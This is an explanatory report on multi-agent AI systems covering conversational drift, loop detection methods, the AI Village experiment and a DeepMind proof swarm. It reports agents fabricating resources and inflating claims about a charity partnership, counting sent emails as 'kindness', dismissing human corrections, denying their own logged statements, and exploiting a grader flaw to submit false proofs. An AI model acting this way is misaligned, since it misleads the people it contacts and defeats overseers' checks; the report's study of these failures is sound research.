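Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training its models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If the same training causes the drift, agreeable models should drift into praise more readily than argumentative ones, and the drift should change as training proceeds.

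The debates show that models differ greatly in agreeableness. When debating copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 scored 0.12 for agreement and Nemotron scored 0.84. But a tendency to argue in debates does little to prevent drift in an open chat. In the LessWrong comparison, Grok and Claude Sonnet invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant to honour it and performed a ritual. Agreeableness also doesn't easily explain GPT-5.2's endless procedures, except in the sense that each copy kept offering the other more help.

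The same post follows OLMo, an open model with published versions from different stages of training. After training on example answers, copies of OLMo repeated polite offers of help to each other, often word for word. After the next stage, which trains the model towards answers that graders prefer, the conversations became more varied and included programming tutorials and fantasy stories with advancing plots, although one would expect this stage to introduce flattery. Late in the reinforcement learning stage that followed, four of five conversations turned to meditative lines such as "I listen. I wait. I am."

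The evidence is thin, with only about five conversations per version, but it suggests that training can greatly change the drift, and not just by making the model more agreeable. The post also raises the possibility that long self-conversations push a model back towards the repetitive habits it had before it became a chat assistant. The word-for-word loops in the early versions fit that idea better than the poetry in the later ones does.

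### Nothing new coming in

Another possibility is that the models run out of material. With no new information coming in from outside, each message can draw only on the conversation so far and on what both models learned in training. If so, pairs of different models should drift too, and a real topic or task should reduce the drift.

Pairs of different models do drift. After the ritual, Sonnet wrote that the exchange showed signs of "pattern-lock" and proposed ending it. Grok agreed, and the two then sent each other the same few symbols. Amplification or agreeableness alone can't easily explain this, since Sonnet had stopped matching the shared mood and criticised the exchange. It makes sense if the models had nothing left to say but the harness kept running them. Opus 4 ended conversations early when it had the option, which is consistent with this explanation.

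A topic seems to help most when rules also block the habits that usually lead the model away from it. GPT-5.2 got stuck when it had climbing as a topic but no rules. When it had no topic, only rules against frameworks, numbered versions and its other habits, it was building a branching decision system again by turn 22. With both the topic and the rules, it stayed on climbing for the whole conversation in each of three runs, although the talk became very technical.

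Having one model play a human user did little to prevent the drift. One instance of Grok, playing a bored office worker, asked another for help with pivot tables. Several turns later, both were writing in capitals about fantasy football and a video game. The pretend worker had no real spreadsheet on which to test the other model's answers.

Of these explanations, the lack of new material best explains when the drift happens. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 writes procedures where Claude Opus 4 wrote Sanskrit, for which differences in training are the obvious candidate. Amplification could explain the capitals and the 2,725 spirals, but it has the least direct evidence.

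### Agents with work to do

Most of these experiments removed the things that keep a working agent on topic, such as customers, tools and a goal. Anthropic found that even when copies of Claude invented a small task for themselves, the structure faded within a few turns. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a booking or coding agent would drift.

A model can still drift this way when it has a task. In automated safety tests where Claude Opus 4 had specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, Anthropic found that it reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one, an automated auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Claude began with a plan for a criminal network that included darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering, and ended with "The gateless gate stands open."

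Project Vend is the closest of these cases to ordinary deployment. Claudius and Cash had real stock, real customers and sales targets, and their inflated messages were still partly about revenue. The agents presumably had few customers at night, and so little to respond to except each other's messages. Prompting solved the problem there, which is encouraging, but GPT-5.2's relapse by turn 22 is a reason to test such a fix over a full night.

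A long chat can also affect later work if the harness keeps it in the context window. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished self-conversations before new requests and found that models generally handled harmful requests more safely. The improvement was larger after conversations that had reached bliss, but those came mostly from different models than the rest. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed. Most models did not refuse more harmless questions, but Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many as before, whether or not its conversation had ended in bliss.

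## Why do ordinary loop detectors miss some of these loops?

The two copies of GPT-5.2 that ended up repeating "Grades are local" would have been easy to catch by checking for repeated text. But they had exchanged new sentences for many turns before that, and some loops never produce identical messages. The loops a detector finds depend largely on how it decides that two steps are the same.

### Exact repeats

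Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give a precise version of the usual rule. Each step of an agent's run consists of a tool call, *a*, and the observation that comes back, *o*, such as the result of a search. Step *t* is a repeat if

(κ(aₜ), oₜ) = (κ(aᵢ), oᵢ) for some earlier step *i*

where κ removes differences in spacing and in the order of the arguments. The observation must match byte for byte. A harness can check this by computing a hash of each pair, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes, and looking it up in a list of earlier hashes. This takes almost no time and needs no model.

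In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and got position (3, 0), but didn't mark that server as visited. Two later searches therefore returned the same position, and both count as repeats. If the agent had marked the server first, the same search would have returned something new and would not have counted as a repeat.

Exact repeats are a useful warning sign. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed in 85% of the runs that contained a repeat and 68% of those that didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% and 12%, respectively. Harder tasks may cause both the repetition and the failure, so these gaps don't show how much harm the repeats do.

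Memory compression makes repeats more common. Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history in context, and in 57.3% when the harness replaced older steps with a summary. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the latest call and its result. The model then repeated the call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was kept. A detector therefore needs its own list of past steps, stored where compression can't erase it.

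OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* (2026) describes a guard against repeated tool calls that is off by default. When switched on, it defaults to a warning at 10 repeats, a critical level at 20 and a hard stop at 30. One of its detectors checks for two calls that alternate without progress. Because all of these checks concern tool calls, the guard presumably never compares an agent's ordinary chat replies.

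### Ten messages and a blank field

Suppose a charity's agent orders 2,000 of "the usual leaflets" from a printing firm's agent. The printer's order form needs a size, but the charity's agent has no record of it and the printer's agent can't see old orders. The printer's agent asks what size the leaflets should be, and the charity's agent answers "the same as always". The printer's agent asks for the dimensions and gets "our standard dimensions". It then asks which format to use ("the normal one"), how large each finished leaflet is ("no change from last time") and what measurements to put on the form ("those of our previous order").

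These five requests and five answers have ten different hashes, so an exact-match detector counts no repeats. The call and the observation in Chen and colleagues' pair also change at every step, because each question and each answer is newly worded. Yet the size on the form is still blank. This is a semantic loop, in which the messages differ in wording but add nothing new. Hou and colleagues leave such loops out of IAL-Scan's scope, because source code alone can't show that the answers will be empty.

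The obvious fix is to accept near matches. Chen and colleagues tested several looser definitions of repetition on Qwen3-8B's runs with full history. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means tasks with that kind of repetition had higher odds of failing than tasks without it.

| Kind of repetition | Share of tasks | Share of actions | Odds ratio for failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same call, same result | 28.6% | 6.6% | 1.62 |
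| Near-duplicate call | 75.7% | 46.7% | 0.68 |
| Different call, result already known | 52.3% | 21.1% | 0.69 |
| Same call, new result | 30.0% | 8.9% | 2.00 |
| Switching an argument and switching it back | 3.3% | 0.4% | 3.10 |

A detector for near-duplicate calls would have flagged almost half of all actions, mostly in tasks that were more likely than the rest to succeed. An agent that repeats a call with a slightly different argument is often just searching. The table also fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' own rule, which allows a repeated call if it returns something new, because tasks with those repeats had a higher odds ratio than tasks with exact repeats.

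### Comparing meanings by number

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that Ko and Geiping used to compare debates, can also reveal loops. The simplest embedding-based detector measures how similar each new message is to the last few and raises an alarm when the similarity exceeds a threshold.

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, uses a more careful method that looks for a stretch of text that stays in one place. It takes the messages in order and adds each one to the current cluster if it passes two tests:

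- Its similarity to the previous message is at least 0.8.
- With the new message included, every member stays within a set distance of the cluster's centre. Distance here is 1 minus similarity, and the centre is the rescaled average of the members' lists.

The method tolerates two failures in a row and closes the cluster at the third.

Tacheny had an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations" 50 times, making it slightly more fluent each time while keeping its meaning. No two of the listed versions are identical, so exact matching would have found nothing. But the similarity between consecutive versions stayed between 0.82 and 0.95. With a distance limit of 0.2, the method found two clusters, versions 0 to 18 and versions 21 to 50. A limit of 0.3 put the whole run in one cluster, and a limit of 0.1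 produced five clusters.

The rewrites also drifted away from the original sentence. Their similarity to it settled at about 0.75, so a detector that compared each version with the first, at the same threshold of 0.8, would have missed most of the loop.

This method would probably catch the leaflets too, but it failed on Tacheny's other prompt, which told the model to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea. Similarity between neighbours mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and the method found no clusters at any setting, even though the model was following the same instruction over and over. Two agents that kept contradicting each other with new arguments each time could escape detection in the same way.

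Embeddings can also hide small differences that matter. Offers to print the leaflets for £480 and for £440 would probably score as nearly identical, although the second may settle the deal. Tacheny tested one small model with two deliberately extreme prompts, so these thresholds need testing on a working system's own traffic before they are used there.

### Asking a second model

A language model can compare meanings more flexibly than a similarity score can. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as a "repetition guard" in tests at the UK AI Security Institute. The tests allowed up to 999 answers per problem. In one version, the model being tested was told only that its answer had been saved, so it might have kept rephrasing the same answer until it had used several million tokens.

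After each answer, the guard looks back through the run until it reaches a turn in which the model did something else, such as run code. If that stretch contains three or more answers, the guard sends them all to GPT-4o mini and asks whether they mean the same thing. If the reply is yes, the guard ends the run.

A detector that requires three answers in a row would miss a model that ran one trivial command before each answer. McFadyen and colleagues dropped that requirement for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which models often compute for a long time between answers.

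For the leaflets, the judge would have to compare the printer's questions with each other, because each question differs from the answer that follows it. The judge would also be reading text that another company's agent wrote, and an answer such as "Thanks, that moves us forward" could persuade a weak judge that the agents had made progress.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has a similar judge. A change proposed in Google's code repository would delay the first check from 30 turns to 40 and lengthen the default gap between checks from 3 turns to 10. It would also instruct the judge to examine file paths, line numbers and content, so that it doesn't mistake the same edit across many files for a loop. These changes should reduce false alarms, but the leaflet exchange lasts only five rounds and might end before the first check. The count also appears to restart with each new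 prompt, so the judge might never run if each incoming email counted as one.

### Measuring progress

Instead of comparing messages, a detector can check whether the task has moved. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents, follows the state of the agent's surroundings, such as its position in a maze. A cycle is a series of actions that ends in the state where it began, and an action that changes nothing counts as a cycle of one. The first time round may be honest exploration, so only immediate repeats of the same cycle count as looping:

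loop ratio = actions spent in repeated cycles ÷ all actions

Suppose an agent pushes against the same wall five times and takes five useful steps. Four of the pushes are repeats, so the ratio is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.

In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, Mistral-7B spent 63.3% of its actions in loops and DeepSeek-V3.2 spent none. Size helped less on phone tasks in AndroidWorld, where Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model than Mistral-7B, spent 32.6% of its actions in loops. Looping less did not guarantee good results, since an agent can wander without repeating itself.

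For the leaflets, the state could be the order form. Its size field is blank before and after every question, so each round is a cycle. But *TIDE* requires the actions in two cycles to match exactly, and the questions are worded differently, so the loop ratio would still be zero. If the state included the message thread, there would be no cycle, because the thread grows with every message.

The harness could catch this loop with a simpler rule that stops the exchange when no required field on the form has changed for three rounds. But the rule needs a form or some other list of what the task requires, and many tasks have none. It would also cut off an agent that was ruling out causes of a fault one by one and had nothing to enter yet.

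### False alarms

Polling is the clearest example of useful repetition. An agent that asks every minute whether a long program has finished makes the same call and gets the same "still running" each time. Every check after the first is a loop by Chen and colleagues' definition. OpenClaw has a separate detector for known polling tools, and its documentation warns that strict settings can block legitimate repeated calls.

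Successive drafts cause the same trouble for embeddings, because an editor's last ten versions of a paragraph would look like a loop, just as Tacheny's 50 sentences about music do. Even a single answer can trigger a false alarm. In *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes asking for the internet address 2001:db8::1 in binary, which contains 98 zeros in a row. Cursor flagged the model as stuck in a repeating pattern and cut off the answer.

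False alarms matter more when loops are rare. Suppose 1 exchange in 100 is a loop, and a detector catches 95% of loops but also flags 5% of normal exchanges. Out of 10,000 exchanges, it flags 95 loops and 495 normal ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are real. A company that ended every flagged exchange would mostly cut off useful work.

Milder responses may achieve little. When Chen and colleagues blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning, Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block, and used slightly more tokens. Reminding the model that it was stuck didn't help either, and ending the run reduced its success rate from 25.1% to 21.7%. Gemini CLI responds to identical calls with a reminder and stops the run if it detects them again, according to a comment in the source code of Koda, another coding agent. Stronger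 models may respond better to reminders than Qwen3-8B did.

Training worked much better. Chen and colleagues took moments when the model had looped and trained it to prefer the action that later got it out. The share of runs with a repeat fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, while the success rate stayed about the same. However, repeated calls that return new information also fell, from 10.6% of the model's steps to 5.8%.

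### Always new, never nearer

The hardest loops to detect contain something new in every message. *Gemini-3-flash fails to translate korean text to japanese text*, a post on Google's developer forum, gives a single-agent example. The model translated a sentence and detected a Korean character left in the Japanese. It tried again and removed that character, but another appeared elsewhere. According to the user, most attempts fell into an endless loop like this.

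Each attempt differed from the one before, and each had a good reason. An embedding detector would rate the sentences as nearly identical, but it would do the same during careful proofreading. A judge asked whether the attempts were equivalent could fairly answer no, since they contained different errors. Counting the remaining Korean characters would reveal the problem, but only someone who already expected that kind of error would have set up the count.

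Loops can be even harder to detect when two agents are involved. GPT-5.2's numbered contracts gained new clauses with each version, so they would have passed a test for new content and even a crude test for progress. A stricter test would have needed a definition of a finished contract, which nobody had given.

A detector can't distinguish some loops from slow work by their messages alone. If a printer keeps asking a charity what size its leaflets are, the sixth question might reach a person who knows that they are A5. Until then, the thread would be the same as one that continues for another thousand messages.

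### What carries over from email

Rewording a message can't defeat email's protections, and agent software has versions of some of them. OpenClaw (2026) labels messages sent from one session to another as "inter_session", so that readers of a transcript can tell them from messages by outside users. The label resembles email's Auto-Submitted header, but its stated purpose is to identify the source, and it is kept in OpenClaw's own records.

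Email's rule for that header would be too strict for agents anyway. It bars programs from automatically answering automatic messages, so two agents couldn't reply to each other to arrange something as simple as a dental appointment.

Palme's abandoned reply counter is a better fit. A limit of ten replies, for example, would allow ordinary business and still end the leaflet exchange. But both companies' software would have to pass the count on, which requires a shared standard.

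A reply counter would fit most naturally in Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google launched in April 2025 for agents from different companies. In the protocol's 2025 versions, an agent can mark a task as needing more input, as the printer's agent would do each time. Those versions don't limit the number of such requests or define a reply counter, though developers can attach their own data.

Turn limits are more developed. The owner of an OpenClaw installation can lower the default limit of five reply turns but can't raise it. Such a limit would stop the leaflet exchange before its tenth message, however the messages were worded, but not if the agents wrote to each other by ordinary email or chat. Limits within products will matter more as messaging between agents becomes standard. In recent versions of Claude Code, a user's sessions can message one another without the user enabling anything,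 provided the requirements for messaging are met.

Labels and shared counters need cooperation from the other side, but a cap on replies, like a spending ceiling, doesn't. The charity could allow its agent 20 messages a day in total with any one outside address, counting both directions. Counting by address matters, because an agent can easily start a new thread and reset a count for the old one. With 300 tokens per message and one continuous thread, the two agents would read at most

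300 × (20 × 19) ÷ 2 = 57,000 tokens

of each other's messages in a day, plus their fixed instructions. A ceiling on the agent's total spending would cover partners that write from several addresses.

A message cap will sometimes interrupt an exchange that needed one more message, so the harness should pass the thread to a person when it reaches the limit. In the leaflet case, someone at the charity would need about ten seconds to type "A5". Embeddings, judges and progress checks can send the thread to that person sooner, and their mistakes do less harm when they only prompt a review.

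## What happened when models from several companies worked together for months?

In the AI Village, agents from rival companies have shared a group chat every weekday since April 2025. Most of the exchanges described so far involved two agents and lasted minutes or hours. The nonprofit Sage runs the project and writes about it on its website, AI Digest, and a blog also called AI Village. In this field experiment, the agents act on the real internet, and some of their emails reach strangers.

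The Village opened with four agents, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. They ran for two hours a day to raise money for charity, and AI Digest puts their total at $1,984. Models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot joined later. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account by Kozobarich, describes 27 agents running eight hours a day in 2026.

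Binksmith describes the harness in *How the AI Village works*. Each agent has its own Linux computer and a Google account. Its prompt contains basic instructions, its memory file, the recent chat and its latest actions. The model picks one action, such as a click or a chat message. The harness carries it out and prompts the model again, so an agent keeps running even if nobody has written to it.

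About every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to note what it wants to keep. The harness adds the note to the memory file and starts a new session without the rest of the old one. When the file gets too long, the agent shortens it. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile of one of the oldest residents, gives an average of 176 actions an hour. At that rate, the agent would write about 35 notes in an eight-hour day.

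### The contact list that never existed

In May 2025, the organisers asked the agents to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. OpenAI's o3 began referring to a mailing list of 93 people, which it had made up. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 told Claude Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

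All four agents then searched for the list for four days, although people in the chat kept telling them that it did not exist. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the organisers' review of the year, gives a figure of more than eight hours (Tekofsky), which fits the Village's schedule of two hours a day at the time. At one point o3 reported hashes for files that weren't there. An organiser finally told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the data and that they had all then recorded it (AI Digest).

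The error spread through ordinary steps. When o3 mentioned the list, the harness put that message into every agent's prompt. Sonnet acted on it and left a file with the number 93 in its name, which looked like a second source. The agents then wrote the list into their own memories. In later sessions, each agent could read about the list in its own notes without seeing o3's original message.

By then several memories and a file agreed, but they all went back to one invention. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the list exists, and a colleague is four times as likely to mention it if it is real. One mention raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. Three independent mentions raise them to

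4³ to 9 = 64 to 9, or about 88%.

If two of the three colleagues are repeating the first, the correct figure is still 31%. Their messages would look the same if each had got the information independently, so an agent has to find out where each colleague got it.

Agreement can also lead agents to abandon a true claim. In a game the agents played in 2026, some of them were secret saboteurs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was one. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out. Sonnet 4.5 denied having said it, even after another agent produced the timestamped logs. Kozobarich reports that others began to doubt the evidence and that Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information", although the information was correct.

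Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to 96% of 450 requests from other agents, according to its profile. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 agreed to 87% of 74. These were requests to do something, and an agent that accepts nearly every task might still question a factual claim, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the contact list.

Corrections from people did not settle matters either, because the agents weighed them against their own records. Kozobarich describes a search for a non-existent document, possibly the same contact list, in which the agents interpreted the humans' correction as gaslighting. Their logs showed that they had searched, and they took this as evidence that the document existed. In a later history of the Village, a copy of Opus 4.5 praised the agents because they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

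### How a rejection became a partnership

In October 2025 the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web page that checks which benefits a person may qualify for, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a post by AI Village's organisers, describes what happened next.

Only Heifer International answered. One staff member replied to Opus 4.1 and another to Sonnet 4.5, and both declined. Opus 4.1 treated its reply as a rejection. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this gave them "social proof".

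The claim then grew in emails to other charities. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and later that a senior director had tested it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted it. Opus 4.1, which had a correct account of its own rejection, eventually described the tool as validated by Heifer and "deploying globally". Kozobarich found that by the end, agents were telling people that Heifer used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut its screening time by 90%.

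Summaries encourage this kind of growth because a claim is more likely to survive them than the doubt attached to it. Suppose an agent always keeps the claim when it rewrites its memory, and keeps the words "but they declined" nine times out of ten. The chance that the qualification is still there after ten rewrites is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%,

and after twenty it is about 12%. Once the words are gone, the agent can't recover them from the summary. It would have to search the logs, and a note that sounds settled gives it no reason to.

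However, forgetting can't fully explain the false emails, because Opus 4.1's memory contained both the rejection and the "social proof", and the harness included that memory in every prompt. The agent most likely wrote them because it was writing sales pitches, for which only the "social proof" was useful.

The next campaign is further evidence that the agents' false claims did not come only from passing messages to one another. The agents made a daily puzzle game and wrote to games journalists and podcasters about it. In the Heifer case, the shared chat had given all the agents the same false starting point. This time no agent had supplied a misleading claim to the others, and most started out accurate. After about five to ten emails they still began inventing things, including testimonials from teachers and a rollout at healthcare organisations, so a single agent can inflate its own claims.

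In two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails across the two campaigns. Most of the emails contained errors, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) quotes an earlier version of the organisers' post, which said that the agents had sent about 300. The organisers' correction reduces the number of recipients roughly tenfold.

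GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar exaggerations about Heifer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate ones. Seven emails are too few to show that Gemini would have stayed accurate over dozens.

The organisers initially found no case of an agent stating an intention to lie and then lying. In a later review of 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning, they found 64 cases of stated intent to fabricate, or about one in 1,700. So agents probably made most of their false claims without stating any plan to deceive, which makes the claims harder to catch by reading the agents' reasoning.

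### No sign of being finished

The Village's goals seldom have a clear end, unlike a booking agent's task, which is finished when the appointment is in the calendar. The harness also keeps prompting the agents until the day is over.

In 2025 the organisers gave the agents a tool for asking people to do physical tasks and suggested that they brainstorm uses for it. Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 Pro scaled this down to a scavenger hunt, but the agents then took turns adding to it and praising each other's additions, much like the pairs of models that drift into praise. After five minutes the plan had become the "Global Data Mosaic", with buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and events across 24 time zones, and o3 was drawing a flowchart for the data.

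Kozobarich points out that each addition made sense given the one before. A hunt needs locations, locations need records, and records seem to need a dashboard. The plan kept growing, and no agent had the job of asking whether anyone could carry it out. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents later lost two full days on a simpler version with photo submissions because only o3 could open the link to the form.

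Kozobarich compares this with an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000. The agents added more process after warning each other about getting bogged down in it.

Agents tend to pick something they can count when a goal has no visible end. Just before Christmas 2025, the organisers asked the agents for as many "random acts of kindness" as possible, and said an act counted only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. The agents began sending thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. They instead judged an act successful when Gmail showed the message as sent and the Sent folder's count rose by one.

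AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) records 157 acts by Christmas Day and one confirmed warm reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs. Willison used the Village's public logs to reconstruct the email to Rob Pike, a creator of the Go programming language. Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the record of a code change, then wrote and sent the message in several sessions over about six minutes. It noted that the Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59 messages, reported the act complete and started looking for the next recipient.

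Pike was furious. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied only "Stop." The organisers banned unsolicited email and now require agents to get approval before contacting people who haven't written to them first. Willison had argued that a person should have reviewed such emails all along, and the organisers conceded that they should have acted after the poverty campaign. The agents' influence on each other explains less of this episode than of the Heifer claims. The ten agents had been given the goal of performing as many acts as possible, and one agent alone might have done much the same.

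The largest count comes from ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents. The Village's agents reached it in March 2026, when their goal for the week was to interact with agents outside the Village (AI Digest, *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!*, 2026). By late May the site had 37 writers, 3,366 posts and 187,460 comments. One Claude Opus agent had written 187,270 of the comments, or 99.9%, according to AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026).

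The Village ran for four hours each weekday that spring, or about 190 hours between the start of that goal and the post. Opus would have had to publish nearly 1,000 comments an hour, one every 3.7 seconds, far faster than the Village's agents click and type. It almost certainly wrote a script. Others posted only 190 comments, so Opus can't have been answering people or agents who replied to it. ClawPrint is better evidence of what one agent can do to a small site with no limit on comments than of a reply loop.

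Other agents did keep each other going. In two pairs, one agent's output gave the other something to do, and the response invited more output. In the autumn of 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote poems, and Claude Opus 4.8 published them, caught reused titles and cheered every hundredth one. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that they reached 4,634 poems, 4,631 of them distinct. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Gemini 3.1 Pro spent days certifying the rising counts of text fragments that Opus 4.5 announced, from 845,000 upwards.

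These counts often had little to do with the goal. Opus 4.7 was supposed to attract daily players to a number puzzle it had made. The puzzle peaked at 32 players on its second day and settled at around ten. The agent responded by writing 956 numbered essays, among other things, but none of this measurably changed the number of players.

Agents can also stop too early. Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes before the end of the day after promising to make progress, and when one agent announced that it was wrapping up, others did too. The organisers added an automatic reminder for idle agents. But prompting that gets an idle agent working again also gives an agent with nothing left to do a reason to produce something.

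### What improved, and what the agents fixed themselves

Models released in late 2025 lacked several of their predecessors' faults. Tekofsky writes that o3 regularly invented resources, such as a phone or a budget, and abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets, and that GPT-5.2 had done neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro had expressed despair and published a plea for help, while Gemini 3 Pro kept working after setbacks.

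Better models are probably part of the reason, but other things changed as well. The organisers removed o3, the Village's most prolific source of errors, after it had spread false information for months. They had also closed the chat to viewers, who sometimes helped the agents and sometimes sent them on pointless errands. Agents still made some things up. During the March 2026 goal, they repeatedly said they had opened requests on GitHub, a code-sharing site, when they had not. This time they noticed, and went back to check which of more than 30 requests were real.

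The agents have also helped each other break out of loops. The organisers devoted a week in September 2025 to mutual "therapy", and the agents coached one another to stop retrying things that weren't working. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had repeatedly posted "I will wait", stayed silent for more than 175 minutes.

In June 2026, the organisers asked all the other agents to help Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had spent weeks blaming its failures on an adversary inside its computer. Gemini mostly fails because it clicks in the wrong place. The agents urged it to run two simple checks, fetching a web page from the command line and simulating a software installation. Both worked, and Gemini formally withdrew its theory.

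AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the breakthrough came nine minutes after the intervention began, and that the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later. But according to the agent's November profile, the retraction "didn't hold for long". Still, this is one of the more encouraging episodes, because the agents got Gemini to test its belief against something outside the chat. In the contact-list case, nobody could produce a comparable test that the agents would accept, and when a search found nothing, it only led to another search.

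AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes another loop during the rescue, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 offered a series of educational games about forty times, even after several agents had asked it to stop. Meanwhile, several helpers typed into Gemini's computer at once and garbled the commands, until one proposed that only one agent should type.

Gemini 3.1 Pro found a way to avoid circular conversations on its own. It noticed that the Village's agents were mostly talking to themselves on social sites for agents, so it listed the threads in its memory and stayed out of them. When it later condensed that memory, it turned the practical note into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation", which kept the rule but left out the reason for it. This did little harm because the threads were worth avoiding, but an agent that has lost the reason for a rule can't tell when the rule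 has stopped being useful.

The shared chat that spread the false contact list also sometimes helped the agents. When they competed to finish as many online games as they could in a week, they used it to announce which games were going well, and others switched to those. Tekofsky found that the copiers scored higher than they would have alone. In repeat runs without a shared chat, agents stuck with whichever game they had tried first.

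### One village, one copy of each model

The organisers describe the Village's events as existence proofs, which show what can happen but not how often. The Village normally runs one instance of each model, with one memory. Tekofsky gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recorded a string of interface errors early on and came to expect more. A fresh copy might not have come to expect them, and observing one instance can't establish whether the model or its history was responsible.

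The Village also has no control group, although the organisers have made a few comparisons. They ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 in a different harness for four months and noticed no major difference in competence. They also gave some Village goals to a single agent working alone, which typically did about as well as the whole group. If that result holds up, the extra agents added little besides cost, but Tekofsky gives no figures for it.

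The Village's organisers choose which episodes to write about, and Binksmith says they can surface only a fraction of what happens. AI models write the timeline and the profiles, which carry a warning about possible errors. The timeline wrongly lists no responses to the poverty campaign, although the organisers describe the two from Heifer in their own post. Researchers can check such points themselves because the project has released more than a year of transcripts.

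The OpenClaw study by Shapira and colleagues is the closest comparison that has published logs. Its agents showed little initiative, while the Village's agents wrote hundreds of essays. Differences between the two harnesses probably explain much of this gap, since the Village's harness prompts its agents continuously and gives them goals that last for weeks.

In both studies, agents treated agreement as proof. In an OpenClaw case that Kozobarich describes, two agents correctly rejected a manipulation attempt. But both had relied on the same identity signal, which an attacker might have compromised, and they counted their agreement as a second check.

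Neither study isolates the effect of the group. Kozobarich cites a more controlled experiment on the "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share. The researchers put agents into group discussions where other agents argued for false claims about checkable facts, then tested the agents' memories and found that they had adopted the false claims. This supports the explanation of the contact list better than any single episode in the Village can, because the researchers had planted the claims and knew they were false.

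## How fast can an error or a bad practice spread through a large group of agents?

The invented contact list kept four agents in the AI Village busy for four days. In a group of 100 agents at Google DeepMind, a way of cheating ran its course in 27 minutes.

### Thirty-four false proofs

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind researchers gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical statements to prove. The statements ranged from simple problems to open conjectures, according to Clark in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and an automatic grader accepted or rejected each submission.

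The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library. Whenever the grader accepted a proof, the system copied it into the library. Every agent's instructions forbade cheating and warned that the grader would catch it. But Constantin (2026) points out in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that only the grader enforced this rule. She adds that the researchers had set out to study collaboration, not cheating.

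In the first 57 minutes of the run, from 11:18 to 12:15, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes the group had falsely "solved" the other 34. The false proofs arrived every 48 seconds on average, compared with every 92 seconds for the genuine ones, although the problems still open were presumably harder.

Clark gives the researchers' division of the agents into four groups:

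| Group | Share | Response to the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiters | 9% | Used it despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then used it |
| Objectors | 24% | Refused to use it and protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed it |

The cheating stopped because the problems ran out, so 14% is not a natural limit. Excluding prover-theta, 37 agents noticed the flaw and 13 of them (35%) used it. If the 62 unaware agents had also noticed it and used it at the same rate, about 22 more would have cheated. That is only a guess, since the agents that noticed first may have differed from the rest.

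### Why the objectors could not stop it

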